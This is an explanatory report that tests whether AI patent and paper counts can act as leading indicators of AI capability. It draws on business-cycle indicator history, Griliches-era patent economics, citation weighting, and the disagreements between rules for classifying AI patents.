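# Patent and publication counts as leading indicators of AI capability

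## What would make a count a leading indicator of AI capability?

Governments, universities and think tanks count AI patents and research papers by year, country and company, and readers often take rising totals as a sign that better AI systems are coming. Those readers are treating the counts as a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the thing it is used to predict, as machinery orders tend to fall before a recession. A coincident indicator changes at about the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Patent and paper counts could be any of these for AI capability, or they could mostly track something else, such as how many patent lawyers and doctoral students the field employs.

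### What the counts contain

A patent is a temporary right to stop other people from using an invention. To get one, an inventor files a patent application, which must describe the invention closely enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it. The patent office keeps the application confidential for a period called the publication lag, which is up to 18 months in the United States, and then publishes it. If examiners find that the invention is new and inventive, the office issues a patent grant, which can come long after the filing. A company that wants protection in several countries files in each, so statisticians group the documents for one invention into a patent family and count the family once.

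"AI patents in 2024" has no single meaning. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts patents granted, with 3,866 worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024. It also counts computer science papers on AI, with about 102,000 in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024.

The term "paper" is also ambiguous. Traditionally, a paper has passed peer review, in which other researchers check the work before a journal or conference accepts it. But AI researchers often post a preprint on a public server such as arXiv before review, and sometimes no reviewed version follows. By Stanford HAI's classification, about 62,500 of the 2024 papers were in such repositories, roughly as many as appeared at conferences and half as many as in journals.

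Researchers measure how good an AI system is with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which they score and compare systems. A classic one is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that a system must sort into categories. Patent and paper counts don't measure capability, so any test of them as leading indicators also needs data that do. The data behind *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) include ImageNet scores and the ratings of chess programs, along with yearly numbers of AI papers and patents.

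### Capability and adoption

Here, AI capability means what the best AI systems can do, measured by their performance on tasks, and AI adoption means how widely people and firms use AI. Either can increase without the other. A laboratory's model may solve problems that no earlier system could solve before any business uses it, and a ten-year-old image classifier may spread through hospitals without advancing what the best systems can do.

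Some economists use "capability" to mean something other than what the best AI systems can do. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), a study of Chinese listed firms, defines a firm's "AI capability" as its stock of AI patents, calculated as last year's stock, discounted for age, plus this year's new applications. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) uses a startup's running total of AI patents as its "actual AI capability" to check other measures based on social media posts and job advertisements. These definitions may be sensible for comparing firms, but they make patents and capability the same number, so neither study can support the idea that patent counts rise before the best systems improve.

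### Where leading indicators come from

The idea of leading indicators dates from 1937, when the US economy, after four years of recovery from the Great Depression, fell into another steep recession. According to Moore (1979), in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation, which statistics would best show when the recession was ending. Two of its economists, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, had an answer in six weeks. From 487 monthly or quarterly series, they chose 71 whose timing at past recoveries had been fairly consistent.

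Mitchell and Burns (1938), in *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*, described an ideal indicator with a fixed lead of three or six months, half a century of data and no erratic movements, but admitted that no such series existed. They called their list of indicators a "registering device" and warned readers not to treat it as a "forecasting" machine. They also thought it unsafe to judge the economy from one series or a few.

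Later economists sorted the series by timing. Share prices and the average factory workweek are among those that lead the economy, the workweek because employers trim hours before they dismiss anyone. Industrial production moves roughly with the economy, and bank lending rates and stocks of unsold goods follow it. Moore published a list of this kind in 1950, using data up to 1938, and later checked how it had done at the twelve turning points between 1948 and 1975. The leading series turned early in 89 percent of comparisons at peaks, up from 80 percent in the older data, and in 71 percent at troughs, down from 81 percent. That is a good record, but the group's average lead ranged from 6 months at one peak to 21 at another, so an indicator can correctly signal a downturn and still be nearly useless for predicting when it will start.

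A leading indicator can also be wrong. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes today's US leading index. The group's *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (2022) projected a recession beginning around the end of 2022 or early in 2023, but the economy kept growing through 2023.

Leading indicators are harder to test for AI capability than for the business cycle. Recessions recur, so economists had a dozen turning points to check within 27 years, but AI capability mostly goes up, with a few jumps. Any two rising series will look closely related on a chart, even if they are unrelated, so the fact that patents and capability both rose over a decade is close to worthless as evidence. Business-cycle researchers had a similar problem with economies that rarely shrink. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Cyclical Indicators*, describes their solution, which is to remove the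 long-run trend and look at when growth speeds up or slows down. For AI, the equivalent test is whether the counts accelerated before capability did.

### Four tests

Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, graded series on six criteria: economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past cycles, consistency of timing, smoothness, and "currency" (prompt availability). For AI counts, the useful parts of these criteria can be reduced to four tests.

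The count has to move before capability does, but when events repeat, a lagging series can look like a leading one. Zarnowitz reports that ahead of each of the fifteen US downturns between 1887 and 1937, the lagging series had already hit bottom and started to rise before the leading series peaked. In that case there was a causal link, since rising credit and labour costs squeeze profits and help bring on the next downturn. A wave of AI filings that follows one breakthrough will likewise come just before the next one, so anyone who calls it a leading indicator needs to explain how the filings, or the work behind them, helped produce the later advance.

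The relation has to hold in new data. Moore insisted on testing a method against data that its makers had not used to devise it, preferably data that did not exist yet. This matters more for AI than it did for recessions, because there are hundreds of possible counts (by keyword, patent class, country, company, type of document) and only a handful of jumps in capability to match them against. Anyone who searches through enough counts will find one that just happened to rise a year before each jump.

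The count has to be available promptly. Moore and Shiskin thought a series that came out five or six months late was of little use for deciding whether a turn in the business cycle was under way, even if it met their other criteria well.

The count also has to be hard to inflate, so that it doesn't rise for reasons unrelated to what it stands for. Business-cycle research had this problem with price inflation. Four of the five lagging series on Moore's 1950 list were in current dollars, and after the war rising prices pushed them up even during recessions. The share of turning points that the lagging group missed rose from 13 to 27 percent, and Moore names inflation as one of the causes. That distortion was unintentional, but people who know that patents and papers are being counted can deliberately produce more of them.

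### A true lead that arrives late

The visibility test is the easiest to overlook, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose companies file 1,000 AI patent applications a month. In January 2030 the number jumps to 1,500 because several laboratories have found a better way to train models. In January 2031 the first models trained that way come out and score much higher on every benchmark. The rise in filings led the rise in capability by 12 months.

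But the patent offices publish each application 18 months after filing. An analyst who watches the published data sees 1,000 a month all through 2030 and well into 2031. The jump shows up in July 2031, six months after the models themselves. In general:

warning time = true lead − publication lag = 12 − 18 = −6 months

The filings would have to lead by 21 months to give even three months' notice. Monthly counts are noisy, so a careful analyst would wait for three high months in a row. She would then need the filings from March 2030, which become public in September 2031, and she would be eight months late. An analyst who counts grants would wait even longer.

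A few years later, a historian plots the same applications by filing date, and the chart correctly shows a clear 12-month lead. But nobody could have drawn that chart in 2030. Many charts of patents against technical progress have this problem, so readers can conclude little from a lead on a chart until they know when each point became public.

Preprints avoid most of this delay, since an author can post one on the day the work is finished. But they are also much cheaper to produce than patents, so their counts are easier to inflate.

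### Who, when and which

People who cite these counts tend to conflate three questions that need different evidence. Determining who is ahead requires comparing countries or companies at one moment. Predicting when capability will jump requires tracking one total over time. Predicting which technique will matter next requires looking at which methods the documents describe, and the total hardly matters.

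A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. A country could hold the most AI patents for ten years, and no one could tell from that whether the next leap will come in one year or five. A new method could go from a dozen patents to thousands while the overall count barely changes. The importance of each test also depends on the question. An 18-month delay does little harm to a ranking that changes slowly, but it can ruin a warning about timing.

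### What the counts' users claim for them

On 28 January 2026 the UK government published *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio, 2026), a patent analysis by two University of Warwick researchers with a section headed "Patents as a leading indicator". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported the work, but the findings do not represent government policy. Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio searched US patent documents from 2014 to November 2023 for 41 keywords, such as "neural network". The share of patents they class as AI-related rose from 5.2 to 20.3 percent.

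The paper treats patent statistics mainly as a leading indicator of how skills and knowledge group together, and of which ones people will need to work with AI in different sectors. It also calls the statistics a "bellwether" of technologies that firms may later adopt. Inventors apply for patents before a technology is in wide use, so the paper reasons that applications should give early notice of what employers will want. It distinguishes the inventors who develop AI from the innovators who apply it in a particular field and the diffusers, such as consultants and project managers, who help it spread. This claim about adoption is fairly plausible, because adoption often takes long enough that patents would still give some warning despite an 18-month lag, which the paper mentions in a footnote. But it is not a claim that patents rise before the capability of the best systems does. The paper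 leans that way once, in passing, when it infers an unprecedented rate of "technology development" from the growth in patenting, but it offers no measure of performance to support this.

Their own table suggests that these counts are a poor way to spot the next important technique. In the first eleven months of 2023, 1,049 of the patents mentioned "expert system", a rule-based approach that peaked in the 1980s, while 122 mentioned "large language model", the technology behind ChatGPT, which had come out in November 2022 and was already famous. This is probably partly because many of the documents were written before ChatGPT's release, and their drafters may have used broader terms like "natural language processing". Still, ranking techniques by these counts would have put the year's most important one near the bottom.

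The boldest claim for paper counts comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank whose Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their output of highly cited research over five years. ASPI's *Our Reports* calls this measure a leading indicator of research performance, strategic intent and "potential future science and technology (S&T) capability", and says that the tracker is not meant to assess the current state of play. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker*, the 2026 update on the institute's commentary site, reports that China leads in 69 of 74 technologies and has overtaken the United States in natural language processing. The claim about future capability is hard to disprove because it has no date. If the country that leads in papers does not lead in the technology five years later, it could still do so after that.

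Stanford HAI is more cautious. It treats papers as a signal of research activity, adds that volume does not measure quality, and describes patents as a view of applied innovation and commercial development. It also warns of "notable delays" in both kinds of data. These delays are visible in one chapter of its 2026 report, where the patent and paper counts stop at 2024. The chapter's list of notable AI models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for performance, historical importance or citations, runs through the end of 2025.

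## What did economists learn from using patents to measure innovation?

Economists' first attempt to measure technical progress with patents failed. In the early 1950s, the American economist Jacob Schmookler estimated US total factor productivity, which is how efficiently the economy turns labour and capital into goods. He hoped that patent totals would explain its growth, but the two showed little correlation.

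Schmookler had wanted to use patents to measure the output of invention, but by 1966 he treated them as an index of inventive activity, meaning the hours people spend working out the essentials of a new product or process. Griliches (1998), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey first published in 1990, still considered this measure of effort useful because hardly any statistics on research spending existed before the late 1950s. Even in 1990, the published ones were much less detailed than the patent files.

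Schmookler also found that patenting in industries such as railways and papermaking followed earlier movements in investment and output, and he concluded that inventors respond mainly to demand. Critics objected that scientific discoveries matter too, because they create new things to invent. Griliches agreed that discoveries matter in the long run but thought demand explained more of the year-to-year changes. He found that US patent applications from 1880 to 1987 grew faster in years when private investment was growing and after years when national output had grown, although the two together accounted for only 15 percent of the variation. A surge in patents can therefore result from a boom already under way.

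### Effort, knowledge and patents

Griliches, a Harvard economist who directed research on productivity at the National Bureau of Economic Research, used a small model to separate what patents might measure. Call a firm's spending on research and development (R&D) R, the economically valuable new knowledge that it gains K, and its patents P. Nobody can observe K directly. In the simplest version:

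K = R + u

P = aK + v

The term u covers everything that makes research more or less fruitful than its budget would suggest, including luck. The term v covers everything that makes a firm file more or fewer patents than its new knowledge warrants, such as its legal habits. Putting the first equation into the second gives:

P = aR + au + v

Patents reflect research effort because they rise with a firm's research spending. They also measure output only if they capture the part of a firm's success that its budget does not predict, and if variation in patenting unrelated to success is small enough not to hide it. Otherwise, someone who already knows the firm's research budget learns nothing new from its patents.

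Economists could observe research spending (R) and patents (P), so they started with the correlation between the two. If the errors are independent, this correlation is a lower limit on the correlation between patents and knowledge, because luck in research weakens only the correlation with spending. Griliches warned that the lower limit does not hold if firms patent a random selection of their inventions, unrelated to how much each is worth.

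### Comparing firms, and comparing one firm with itself

In *Patents and R&D at the Firm Level* (1980), Ariel Pakes and Griliches studied 121 large American corporations from 1968 to 1975. They examined whether firms that spend more on research file more patents, and whether a single firm files more in the years when it spends more. In *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity* (1986), Griliches, Pakes and Hall reprinted the results as R-squared values, which give the share of the variation in patents that research spending accounts for.

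| R-squared of patents on R&D | Between firms | Within a firm over time |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of seven industry groups | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Median industry group | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Highest of seven industry groups | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| All 121 firms together | 0.69 | 0.33 |

Griliches rounds the medians to 0.9 and 0.3. The 0.9 is remarkably high for company data, but it drops to 0.69 when all the industries are pooled, probably because industries differ in how many patents they file for the same research budget. Computer companies, for instance, filed fewer than the average firm with the same research spending. Small firms on the stock exchange had more patents per research dollar than large ones, but a small firm usually has to be exceptionally successful to be listed, and it may depend on its patents more than a large firm like General Electric does.

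The relation within a firm is weak for several reasons. One is that a firm's research spending tends to change little from year to year. In this sample, about 98 percent of the variation in research spending (measured in logarithms) was between firms, and only 2 percent was within a firm over time.

Most R&D money pays for development, the long work of turning an invention into a product, but firms tend to file patents early in a project. When a firm's R&D budget jumps, an existing project has probably reached an expensive stage, and the firm may have no more new ideas than before. Each firm's yearly patent counts are also small. In a later sample of 642 firms, more than half applied for fewer than five patents in 1976, and over a fifth applied for none. A change from three patents to five is a rise of two-thirds, but it could easily be chance.

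Patent data can be good enough to rank firms by research effort and still be nearly useless for detecting that one of them has become more inventive since last year.

### Which moved first?

If patents gave early warning of anything inside a firm, we might expect a burst of patents before an increase in research spending. The economist Paul Stoneman argued for something like this. He saw patents as an input to development because firms file first and spend most of the money afterwards.

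In *Is There a Lag?* (1984), Hall, Griliches and Hausman checked both directions of the relationship between research spending and patenting, using 642 firms that did about 90 percent of American manufacturing R&D in 1976. They compared each firm's patent applications from 1975 to 1979 with its research spending in the same year and the three years before. A 10 percent rise in spending was associated with about 3 percent more applications in the same year. Spending in the three earlier years added only about half a percent more. Spending from before the data began also seemed to matter, but they had to infer that effect from a model of how budgets evolve.

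To test Stoneman's idea, economists used a Granger causality test: they predicted each year's research budget from the two previous budgets, then added patents to see if the prediction improved. Patents from the same year helped a little, but patents from earlier years did not. The budgets came close to a random walk, in which the best forecast of next year's figure is this year's.

Hall and colleagues suggested that when research succeeds, a firm files a patent and commits money to development at about the same time. This fits the data, although annual figures cannot show a lead of a few months. Patent numbers are also so noisy that the test could have missed a small effect on later budgets.

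Patents, counted by application date, were a coincident indicator of research spending, meaning that the two rose and fell at about the same time. But outsiders could not see the applications, because the US patent office then kept them secret until it granted the patent. Only 70 to 80 percent of the patents that firms eventually received were granted within three years of filing, so anyone who wanted to know about a company's research would usually have found out sooner from its annual report.

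### The decline in the patent office

The best-known misreading of patent statistics concerns the 1970s. US patent grants peaked around 1970 and fell through most of the decade, while productivity growth slowed across the industrial world. Many people connected the two trends and worried that the United States, or even the whole world, was running out of inventions.

Griliches tested this by calculating how many patents would have been granted if the patent office had always approved the same share of applications at the same speed. He assumed that it approved 65 percent of them, with 61 percent of the approvals coming two years after filing and 25 percent after three. The calculated number of grants stayed nearly flat through the 1970s. Inventors were filing about as many applications as before, but the office was granting fewer of them each year.

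The change was in the patent office's resources. Over the long run, the number of grants rose and fell roughly in proportion to the number of examiners. A campaign to reduce the backlog, begun in 1971, sped up decisions for a while, but then money ran short. Grants dipped sharply in 1979 because the office had no budget to print patents it had already approved. Griliches called this sign of technological decline "nothing more than a bureaucratic mirage".

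The patent office did not account for all of the decline. Applications by Americans also fell by 11 percent between the peak of 1968 to 1971 and the trough of 1977 to 1983. Griliches suspected that the oil shocks and the government's efforts to control inflation were causes. He also found that a 10 percent rise in defence spending was associated with about 5 percent fewer domestic applications, perhaps because military work drew inventors away or moved them into areas where patents matter less. *Introduction to "R&D, Patents, and Productivity"* (Griliches, 1984) describes work by Robert Evenson, who found that patents per scientist and engineer had dropped in almost all of the fifty countries with data.

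That drop could mean that ideas were getting harder to find, or that the average patent represented more innovation than before. Mark Schankerman and Pakes studied Britain, France and Germany, where patents per scientist fell steeply between 1965 and 1975. They estimated what the patents were worth to their owners and found that the total value per scientist was about stable in Britain and Germany and slightly lower in France. Griliches thought the second explanation more likely, but did not consider the matter settled.

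Grants are also hard to compare across countries. In the same period, the French office granted over 90 percent of applications, the British about 80 percent and the German only 35 percent. A French inventor could therefore have far more granted patents than an equally good German one.

### Share prices and the value of patents

Research spending measures only effort, so economists also wanted to compare patents with results. Profits respond slowly to research, but share prices can change as soon as investors revise their view of a company. This let Pakes (1985) study success without waiting years for profits. As Griliches and colleagues explain, he examined whether a firm's share price moved when its patents and research spending changed in ways that their past values did not predict.

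On average, one unexpected extra patent was associated with an $810,000 increase in the firm's market value, and an unexpected $100 of research spending was associated with a $1,870 increase. But only about 5 percent of the variation in share returns came from events that affected both research and patents.

Pakes also estimated that noise, meaning variation unrelated to either research spending or share prices, accounted for about 25 percent of the differences in patent counts between firms and about 95 percent of the changes within a firm over time. An ordinary rise or fall in one firm's count therefore meant almost nothing. A sudden large burst of applications from one company was still good evidence that something important had happened, and changes over five or ten years were more informative than yearly ones.

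After accounting for research spending, Pakes found no evidence that changes in a firm's patents had a significant effect on its market value. In terms of the model above, he could not detect au, the success that a budget does not predict. An earlier study by Griliches had found some extra effect of patents, but his later work with a larger sample left it uncertain. At best, these studies suggest that patents contain a little information about output, and that it is very hard to extract.

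Uri Ben-Zion got a more encouraging result by looking at whole industries. In his data, the total number of patents in an industry seemed to matter more for a firm's market value than the firm's own patents. He took the total as a sign of new technological opportunities that all firms in the industry could use. This would support using aggregate counts, but Griliches and colleagues cautioned that the result could also come from the large errors in any one firm's count.

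### Why most patents are worth little

Patent counts are a noisy measure of innovation mainly because patents vary so much in value. Examiners do not judge how much an invention matters. Firms file on many ideas because they file early, before they can know which will sell, and because a filing costs little compared with what a success could bring. Pakes estimated that owners resolve most of their uncertainty about a patent's value in the first three or four years, and that most find it is worth very little.

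The evidence Griliches collected includes a study by Barkev Sanders and his associates, who in 1957 wrote to the owners of a 2 percent random sample of US patents from three years. Among the patents that were in use and had made money, the average gain was $577,000, but the median was only about $25,000. When they included the patents with losses or no gain, the median was zero or less.

Economists also estimated the value of patents from the fees that owners must pay to keep them in force. An owner who stops paying presumably thinks the patent is worth less than the fee. In Europe, owners dropped about half of all patents within ten years and kept only about 10 percent for the full term. Pakes and Schankerman used these decisions to estimate that the average French or British application was worth about $7,000 to its owner, while the top 1 percent were worth more than $70,000 each. Between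 5 and 10 percent of the patents held half of the total value. These estimates measure the value of the legal right, and the invention itself can be worth a lot more.

In an invented example, two firms, Alder and Birch, each own 100 patents. At both firms, 60 are worthless, 30 are worth $20,000 each and 9 are worth $200,000 each, for a total of $2.4 million. The remaining patent is worth $200,000 at Alder and $50 million at Birch, so Alder's portfolio is worth $2.6 million and Birch's $52.4 million, about twenty times as much. If Alder doubled its filings with the same mix of values, it would have twice as many patents as Birch but a tenth of the value. If Birch had never filed its best patent, its count would be 1 percent lower and its portfolio's value 95 percent lower.

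Now suppose that neither firm is better at inventing, and every patent has a 1 percent chance of being worth $50 million. Among many equally capable firms with 100 patents each, about 37 percent (0.99^100) would have no $50 million patent, and about a quarter would have two or more.

Larger samples average out some of the luck, but perhaps not all of it. The economist F. M. Scherer fitted a curve to the 1957 survey that was so unequal that it had no finite average. With such a distribution, the average of a growing sample never settles, because sooner or later a patent turns up that is worth more than all the earlier ones combined. If that curve is right, even national patent totals are a poor guide to value.

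Griliches worked out how much a count could explain in a milder case. Suppose that the number of patents a firm files in a year varies randomly around its average (he used the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts), and that the value of each patent is independent of the number. Let τ be the standard deviation of patent values divided by their average. Then:

share of the variation in total value that the count explains = 1 / (1 + τ²)

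Estimates of τ from the European fees ranged from about 2 to 3.6. At 2, the patent count explains 20 percent of the variation in value, and at 3.6 it explains about 7 percent. The rest comes from differences in value between individual patents. Griliches applied the higher estimate to a typical firm in his sample, with 13 patents a year. Even if the exact value of each new patent were known, those values would have explained only about 1 percent of the movement in the firm's market value, and the count alone would have explained less than a tenth of a percent.

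### Giving more weight to the important patents

If a small number of patents matter most, they should count more heavily. To identify them, economists tried using forward citations, the references a patent receives from later patents. Patents cite earlier ones partly because the examiner has to establish what was already known. Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested this approach on a single invention, the CT scanner.

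Manuel Trajtenberg searched by computer for US patents on CT scanners, read the abstracts of the 501 he found and discarded 45 that were about something else. For each year he added the number of patents to the number of citations they had received from other CT patents, so a patent with ten citations counted as 11. Separately, in earlier work, he had estimated how much society gained from each year's improvements in scanners, using the sales and technical features of each model on the market.

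The plain patent count closely followed the firms' research spending, as in other studies, while the citation-weighted count closely followed the social gains. Trajtenberg also found that value rose more than proportionally with citations, so a patent with twenty citations was worth more than twice as much as one with ten.

The two counts also differ in timing. The plain count rose from 1 in 1972 to a peak of 115 in 1977. Hounsfield's original patent, the only one for 1972, received 72 citations, while the average patent from 1977 received 1.3. The 25 patents from 1972 to 1974 were about 5 percent of the total but had 24 percent of the weighted count. Weighting moved the centre of the distribution back by 17 months, from late 1977 to mid-1976. In this field, then, the number of patents was a lagging indicator of the important work, and it peaked when firms were crowding into a technology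 whose largest advances had already happened.

This evidence covers only one technology, though a carefully studied one. John Beggs, whose work Griliches summarises in his 1984 introduction, found a five-year cycle in total US patents going back to 1790 and thought it might reflect waves of follow-up inventions after major breakthroughs, which would be the same pattern on a larger scale. But the cycle did not seem to appear in the shorter series of patents counted by application date, so it is weak support.

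Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg (2001), in *Market Value and Patent Citations*, extended the test from one product to more than 4,800 American manufacturing firms over 30 years. They compared each firm's patents with its Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A high Q suggests that investors see value that is not on the balance sheet, such as knowledge. Citation-weighted patent counts correlated more closely with Q than plain counts did, mainly because investors put a high value on firms with very highly cited patents.

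Citations are an imperfect measure too, partly because patent examiners add many of them. Griliches compared these to references that an author adds because an editor insists, which are poor evidence of what influenced the work. Citations can also mislead when used to compare countries. In March 1988 the *New York Times* and *Time* reported that the Japanese were outpacing Americans in innovation, based on how often later patents cited Japanese ones. Trajtenberg replied that a higher citation rate "does not and cannot prove anything by itself". Researchers first need to use an independent measure of value to show what a citation is worth in that setting.

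Economists have also used the stock market to value individual patents. For US patents granted between 1926 and 2010, they estimated each one's value from how the owner's share price reacted to the grant. Because investors look ahead, this gives a value soon after the grant, without waiting for citations. But it measures what the patent is worth to the company, and a minor technical change that keeps competitors out of a market can be more profitable than a major scientific advance. The method also works only for companies with publicly traded shares. A third option is to compare the texts of patents. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) used text comparison to find patents that differ from earlier work and resemble later work.

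No weighting scheme can repair a faulty dataset. The faults are often dull, and they can produce striking results:

- Recent years are incomplete. In one tape of company patents that Griliches and colleagues used, 97 percent of the eventual patents from 1979 applications had already appeared, but only 75 percent of those from 1980 and 17 percent of those from 1981. A chart by year of application would have shown American invention collapsing. This is truncation, and it affects citations even more, because a patent has to appear before anyone can cite it.
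- Categories can be wrong. The US office's statistics once showed a surge of Japanese patents in aircraft, at a time when Japan had only a rudimentary aircraft industry. The statisticians had put all engine patents under both cars and aircraft, and the Japanese patents were for car engines.
- Companies file under many names. A patent may belong to a subsidiary, and firms merge or rename themselves, so a simple search for the parent company's name can miss a large part of what it owns.

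Trajtenberg ended his analysis in 1982 because of the problem with recent years, though he had patents up to 1986. He also tested whether older CT patents had more citations only because they had been around longer, and rejected that explanation by a wide margin. Leaving out recent years doesn't work for someone who wants to know about AI in the past two years.

### Effort, output or value in AI

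Most of this evidence comes from American manufacturing companies in the 1960s and 1970s, and AI developers may behave differently, partly because companies never patent some of their inventions. But it is a sensible starting point for interpreting AI patent counts, and their best-supported use by far is as a measure of research effort. A company with ten times as many AI patents as a competitor in the same business very likely spends a good deal more on research, but a 20 percent rise in its count in one year is weak evidence of anything.

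Patent counts measure research output much less well than they measure research spending. Stanford HAI's count of AI patents granted worldwide rose about 34-fold between 2010 and 2024. If patents mostly follow research spending, a large inflow of money and people would likely produce a rise like this whether or not each dollar yielded more than before. Because the figures count grants rather than applications, part of the rise could also come from patent offices hiring examiners or clearing a backlog. Anyone using the total to measure technical progress would need to check for this first, as Griliches did for the 1970s.

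Patent counts can measure value when researchers weight them, but the best weights, such as citations, take time to accumulate. Hounsfield's patent looked like any other when he filed it. Researchers could tell from its 72 citations that it was the most important in the field, but those citations came only after other firms had built on it, when hospitals were already using CT scanners. An AI patent from this year may be just as important, but for now it counts the same as thousands that their owners will abandon.

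A measure of effort can still give early warning if the effort comes well before the results. In a 1969 study that Griliches considered one of the best of its kind, William Comanor and Scherer found that drug companies' patent applications were related to the number of new products they introduced in later years. But a new drug needs years of trials between the patent and the pharmacy, which leaves plenty of time for the application to become public. An AI company can train and release a new model within months.

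## What counts as an AI patent or an AI paper?

Trajtenberg could check his patents on CT scanners by reading every abstract, but nobody can do that for hundreds of thousands of AI patents. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Patents in the United States and China* that neither country's patent office has an official AI category. Anyone who wants a total therefore has to write a rule for deciding which documents are about AI, and the largest totals from the rules in use are several times the smallest.

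### Four ways to find AI patents

The simplest rule is a keyword search, like the one Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio ran on US patents. The search is easy to repeat, but the result depends on the words that inventors and their lawyers choose. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, ran into this problem in *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026). The report lists about 20,900 patent families on large language models from 2014 to 2025, but only about 1,280 on autoregressive models, which generate text one piece at a time, each based on what came before. Large language models are themselves autoregressive, so WIPO suspects that applicants have switched to the newer name.

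Patent offices also label each patent with codes from a shared classification scheme. *IFI Insights* (2026), a survey of AI by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, identifies "computing arrangements based on biological models", which covers neural networks, as the key code for generative AI. Codes don't depend on the applicant's vocabulary, but a patent on a car that uses AI may have only car codes. Many counts therefore combine codes with keywords. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) describes one such method, which analysts can easily update as new techniques appear. NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science, also combines the two.

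A third rule counts a patent as AI if it cites at least one AI research paper. This finds patents that build on AI research whatever words they use, but it misses every patent that cites no research, and about two-thirds of US patents granted in 2019 cited none.

The fourth rule is a trained classifier. People assemble a set of patents that are about AI and a set that are not. The classifier learns to tell them apart, then sorts millions of others. Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) built a widely used classifier that covers eight areas, including speech, vision and planning.

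### The Oxford comparison

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022) applied one rule of each kind to all the patents that the US office granted from 1990 to 2019: a published keyword list, a citation rule, WIPO's combination of codes and keywords, and the USPTO classifier.

| Rule | AI patents found | Average yearly growth | Growth in the last few years |
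|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 16% | Speeding up |
| Citations to AI papers | 178,004 | 15% | Slowing down |
| Codes and keywords (WIPO) | 158,652 | 14% | Speeding up |
| Trained classifier (USPTO) | 595,047 | 13% | Slowing down |

Together the rules picked out 735,565 patents, but only 10,859 were in all four sets. The paper reports this overlap as 1.36 percent, but its own totals give nearly 1.5 percent.

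Some of the disagreement arises because the sets differ in size. Even if each smaller set fitted entirely inside the next larger one, the overlap would be at most about 11 percent (67,187 out of 595,047). The actual figure is much lower because the rules also give different results for the clearest cases. Of the patents that contain one of the AI keywords, 84 percent fail at least one of the other three tests. For any two rules, the patents in both sets were at most about 20 percent of the patents in one or both.

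Under all four rules, AI patents grew in number and as a share of all US patents. Growth dipped in the early 2000s, as it did in many other fields, and picked up after 2010. The main question was whether AI is a general purpose technology, one that keeps improving and spreads through the whole economy, as electricity did. All four sets showed signs of this, most strongly in the small keyword set and least strongly in the large classifier set. A later version, *AI Technological Trajectories in Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2023), adds that a few firms own much of the AI patent stock under every rule.

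By 2019, AI made up either 3 percent or 17 percent of new US patents, depending on the rule used to identify AI patents. The recent trend also depended on the rule, which is a worse problem for a forecaster. In 2019, an analyst using the keyword list would have concluded that AI invention was growing rapidly, while one using the USPTO classifier would have concluded that it was levelling off.

Hötte and colleagues suggest that the keyword set grew so much because its terms relate to deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), which had become the focus of AI research. The list came from a 2018 study, by which time researchers already knew that deep learning had succeeded. A keyword list written after a boom tends to capture that boom and may miss a later one that uses different terms.

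### A bad classifier can give a good total

A classifier's quality depends on its precision, the share of the patents it flags that are about AI, and its recall, the share of all AI patents that it flags. Fang and colleagues report a precision of 40.5 percent and a recall of 37.5 percent for the USPTO classifier.

Suppose there are 1,000 real AI patents. The classifier flags 375 of them. Those 375 are only 40.5 percent of everything it flags, so it flags about 926 patents, of which 551 have nothing to do with AI. In general:

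flagged total / true total = recall / precision = 0.375 / 0.405 ≈ 0.93

The total is only 7 percent too low, even though most of the patents in it are false alarms, because these nearly make up for the misses. Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same hand-labelled examples and reached a precision of 97.0 percent and a recall of 91.3 percent. For the same 1,000 AI patents, it would report a total of about 941. The two classifiers would give almost the same total while disagreeing about most of the patents in it. A forecaster who wants to know which firms or techniques are growing needs the right patents, and a plausible total does not show that a classifier has found them. Even the total is reliable only while false alarms and misses stay in balance.

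The newer classifier's scores probably overstate its performance somewhat. Its test cases came from the same labelled collection as its training examples, and Hötte and colleagues describe the non-AI examples in that collection as a random draw from the remaining patents. A random patent is more likely to be clearly unrelated to AI, such as one for a door hinge, than to be a borderline case, such as one for a statistical control system.

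Fang and colleagues also checked their results against citations. They divided how often one group of patents cites another by how often it would do so by chance, so a group that makes up 5 percent of the available patents but receives 20 percent of the citations scores 4. The patents that both classifiers flagged had much stronger citation links with those that only the new classifier flagged than with those that only the USPTO classifier flagged. This is fairly good evidence that the new classifier is better, since its training did not use citations.

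### One world, several totals

Counts of AI patent grants differ widely between sources. In July 2026, Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reported that yearly grants had passed 100,000 for the first time in 2025, based on a figure of 107,279 from IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) already counts 122,511 grants in 2023, after a rise of 29.6 percent, and Fang and colleagues count 183,302 that year in China alone.

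| Source | Year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | 131,121 | Grants worldwide |
| IFI CLAIMS | 2025 | 107,279 | Grants worldwide |
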